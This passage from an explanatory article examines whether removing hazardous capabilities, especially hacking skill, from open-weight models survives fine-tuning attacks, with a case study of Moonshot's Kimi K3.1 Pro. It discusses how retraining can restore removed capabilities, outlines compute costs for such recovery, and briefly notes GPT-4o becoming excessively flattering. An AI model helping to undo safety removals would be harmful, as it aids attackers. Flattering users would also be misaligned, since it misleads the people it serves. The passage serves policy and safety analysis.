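However, such a test gives only a minimum for what attackers could achieve. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a different attack might have recovered more in their own experiments. Testers need to be at least as good at retraining as the attackers, and they have to anticipate methods that nobody has invented yet. Mistakes also can't be undone once the weights are released. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made its closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering, it went back to the earlier version. It could not do that with its open-weight model gpt-oss, whose larger version had more than 3 million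 downloads a month by the time Casper and colleagues wrote.

A standard based on comparison with existing models can also drift. If every developer may go slightly beyond the best model already available, the small increases can add up to a large one, even though no single release seems to cause it.

The test also only shows whether the developer needs removal to work; it can't make a dangerous model safe. If the retrained model is dangerous, the developer can keep the weights private or rely on a removal that is hard enough to undo, which again raises the question of how hard is hard enough.

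### What rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for safeguards sufficiently robust against attacks such as fine-tuning. It sets no minimum number of steps, examples or dollars that an attack must require. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, but lets them set the thresholds.

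A useful requirement would need to be much more specific. For example, it could require that a team with the forget set and $100,000 of computing time be unable to restore more than half of the lost score. It would also need a date for the next review, because the same computing will be cheaper a year later. A rule that specified only a number of training steps would be easy to satisfy even if the capability were easy to recover, since the tester could choose small batches or a low learning rate.

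Outsiders would need information to check such a claim. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what or how much they removed, or how they tested the result.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro became public in November 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. According to the company's account, as summarised by Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model's hacking ability grew steadily with that extra training.

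Moonshot traced the growth to security-related text in mid-training, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks successfully. The company removed the security material from both stages, kept the general programming tasks, and compared the resulting model with one that was also trained on the security material.

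The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026) reports the scores, all of which come from Moonshot, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
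| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Without the data removal, the model scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3. Removing the data reduced that lead by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The model's failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but it still solved about four in five tasks, so it had clearly not lost the capability.

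The absolute scores are harder to interpret. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but when the UK and US institutes tested it on 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, it never gained the same kind of control. Moonshot's test may be much easier, so a score of 81% on it doesn't mean that the model could break into 81% of real systems.

By Moonshot's own figures, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash does better than the released Kimi. Someone looking for an open model with this skill could use DeepSeek's instead, so the removal creates almost no barrier, however much work it would take to restore Kimi's missing 9.5 points.

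Moonshot defends the release by saying that it doesn't want open weights to push the limits of hacking ability, and that closed models released three or more months earlier still outperform K3.1 Pro. It adds that defenders benefit from open models too, for example when they check old software for flaws. The argument about defenders is reasonable, but the comparison with closed models is incomplete because the developer of a closed model can filter requests and close accounts. A closed model may therefore give an attacker less help than a weaker open one.

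Neither Maier nor Constantin mentions any test of how much retraining would restore the lost points. There is reason to expect that fairly little would be enough. Moonshot removed data only from the later stages of training, and Rathi and Radford found that late filtering is far less effective. Attack and defence in computer security also draw on much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues list filtering such closely connected skills as an open problem. The general programming ability that Moonshot kept probably supports much of the hacking ability it wanted to reduce.

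A model's size is a modest obstacle to recovering a removed capability. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 70 H100 chips before any training began. Renting those chips at $4 an hour each would cost $280 an hour, and compressing the weights would reduce the number of chips needed. Making so many chips work together takes more expertise than fine-tuning a small model on one chip.

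Moonshot can measure the recovery cost more easily than most researchers because it already has the version trained without the cuts. It could retrain the released model until that model also solved 90.5% of the tasks, then publish the cost.
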